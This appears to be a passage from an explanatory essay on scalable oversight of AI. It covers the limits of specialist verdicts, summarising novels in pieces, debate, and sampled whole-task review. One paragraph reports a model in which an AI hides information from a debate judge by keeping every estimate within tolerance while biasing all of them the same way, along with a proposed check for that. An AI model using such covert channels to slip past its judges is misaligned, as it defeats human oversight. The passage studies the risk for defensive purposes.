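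The experiments used simulated specialists, who were always right because Yin and colleagues generated their verdicts from answer keys. On medical abstracts, the "no" verdicts gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary right answers. Real specialists would make some mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If their mistakes shifted *q* by one percentage point, the estimate would move by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16 options.

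The method also works only if the right answer falls within somebody's field. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, with engineers confirming that a fault doesn't come from their own component. But in the online shop that added cents to dollars, the fault was in how the two price functions were combined, so the engineers responsible for them could both truthfully say that theirs worked.

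### Putting context back

The simplest remedy is to pass summaries along with each piece. Wu and colleagues gave their model summaries of earlier passages with each new one. This helped, but it evidently didn't prevent every mistake like the one about the marriage. Summaries of earlier passages also can't show that a detail will matter later, as clues in a mystery novel do. And if a character's resentment builds up through dozens of small remarks, each may be too minor to be included in even the first summary. The system had to leave out almost everything, because it reduced about 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to at most 384.

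GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so the work no longer has to be divided to fit that limit, but the person who checks the summary has no more time to read than before.

Judges could instead ask for context when they need it. Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the book might stop errors from building up, but they left this for later work because it would have complicated the task and the models could read very little text. Consulting the book would help most when a summary is confusing or contradicts itself. The marriage proposal was neither confusing nor contradictory, so a judge would have had no reason to look it up. Smear screeners using FocalPoint had the same problem.

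Debate has an advantage here because the judge doesn't have to be suspicious. An opposing AI that has read the chapter has a reason to quote the line about dancing, which would settle that case. A single quotation wouldn't be enough when the case depends on dozens of small remarks. Ought's rebuttals failed for this reason when the evidence was scattered across a review.

A third remedy is to have someone review the whole task. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give a mathematical reason why this could be necessary even when the verdict is right and every step is acceptable. In their model, an AI reports a series of probabilities, and the judge accepts any that are close enough to the truth. If the judge allows an error of two percentage points, an AI could make a hundred estimates that are all two points too high, and each would pass. It could use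 this pattern to convey something the judge never asked about, and the amount it can convey grows with the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for errors that are consistently in the same direction. This is more work for the judge and limits only that strategy, but it shows that a reviewer can look for some patterns without reading everything.

A whole-task reviewer also has to do more than approve a finished draft. The sub-tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* ended with a review of the AI's combined answer, but the catch rate still fell. Reviewers might do better if they formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer, and were asked directly about the whole, as the Korean translation experiment suggests.

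Reviewing everything this way would cancel the savings from dividing the work, but reviewing a sample might not. If reading the book costs 50 times as much as an ordinary check, having someone read it for one summary in 50 would roughly double the total cost. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an error that only a reader of the whole book could find. Among 1,000 summaries, the reviewer would read the books behind 20 and have a 64% chance of coming across at least one such error. Most of the roughly 50 flawed summaries would still get through, but finding one would give the developers some evidence that their small checks were missing something. They could review samples this way only for books and other work that a person can still judge as a whole. For work that nobody can judge as a whole, they would have to assume that the small checks miss errors at a similar rate.
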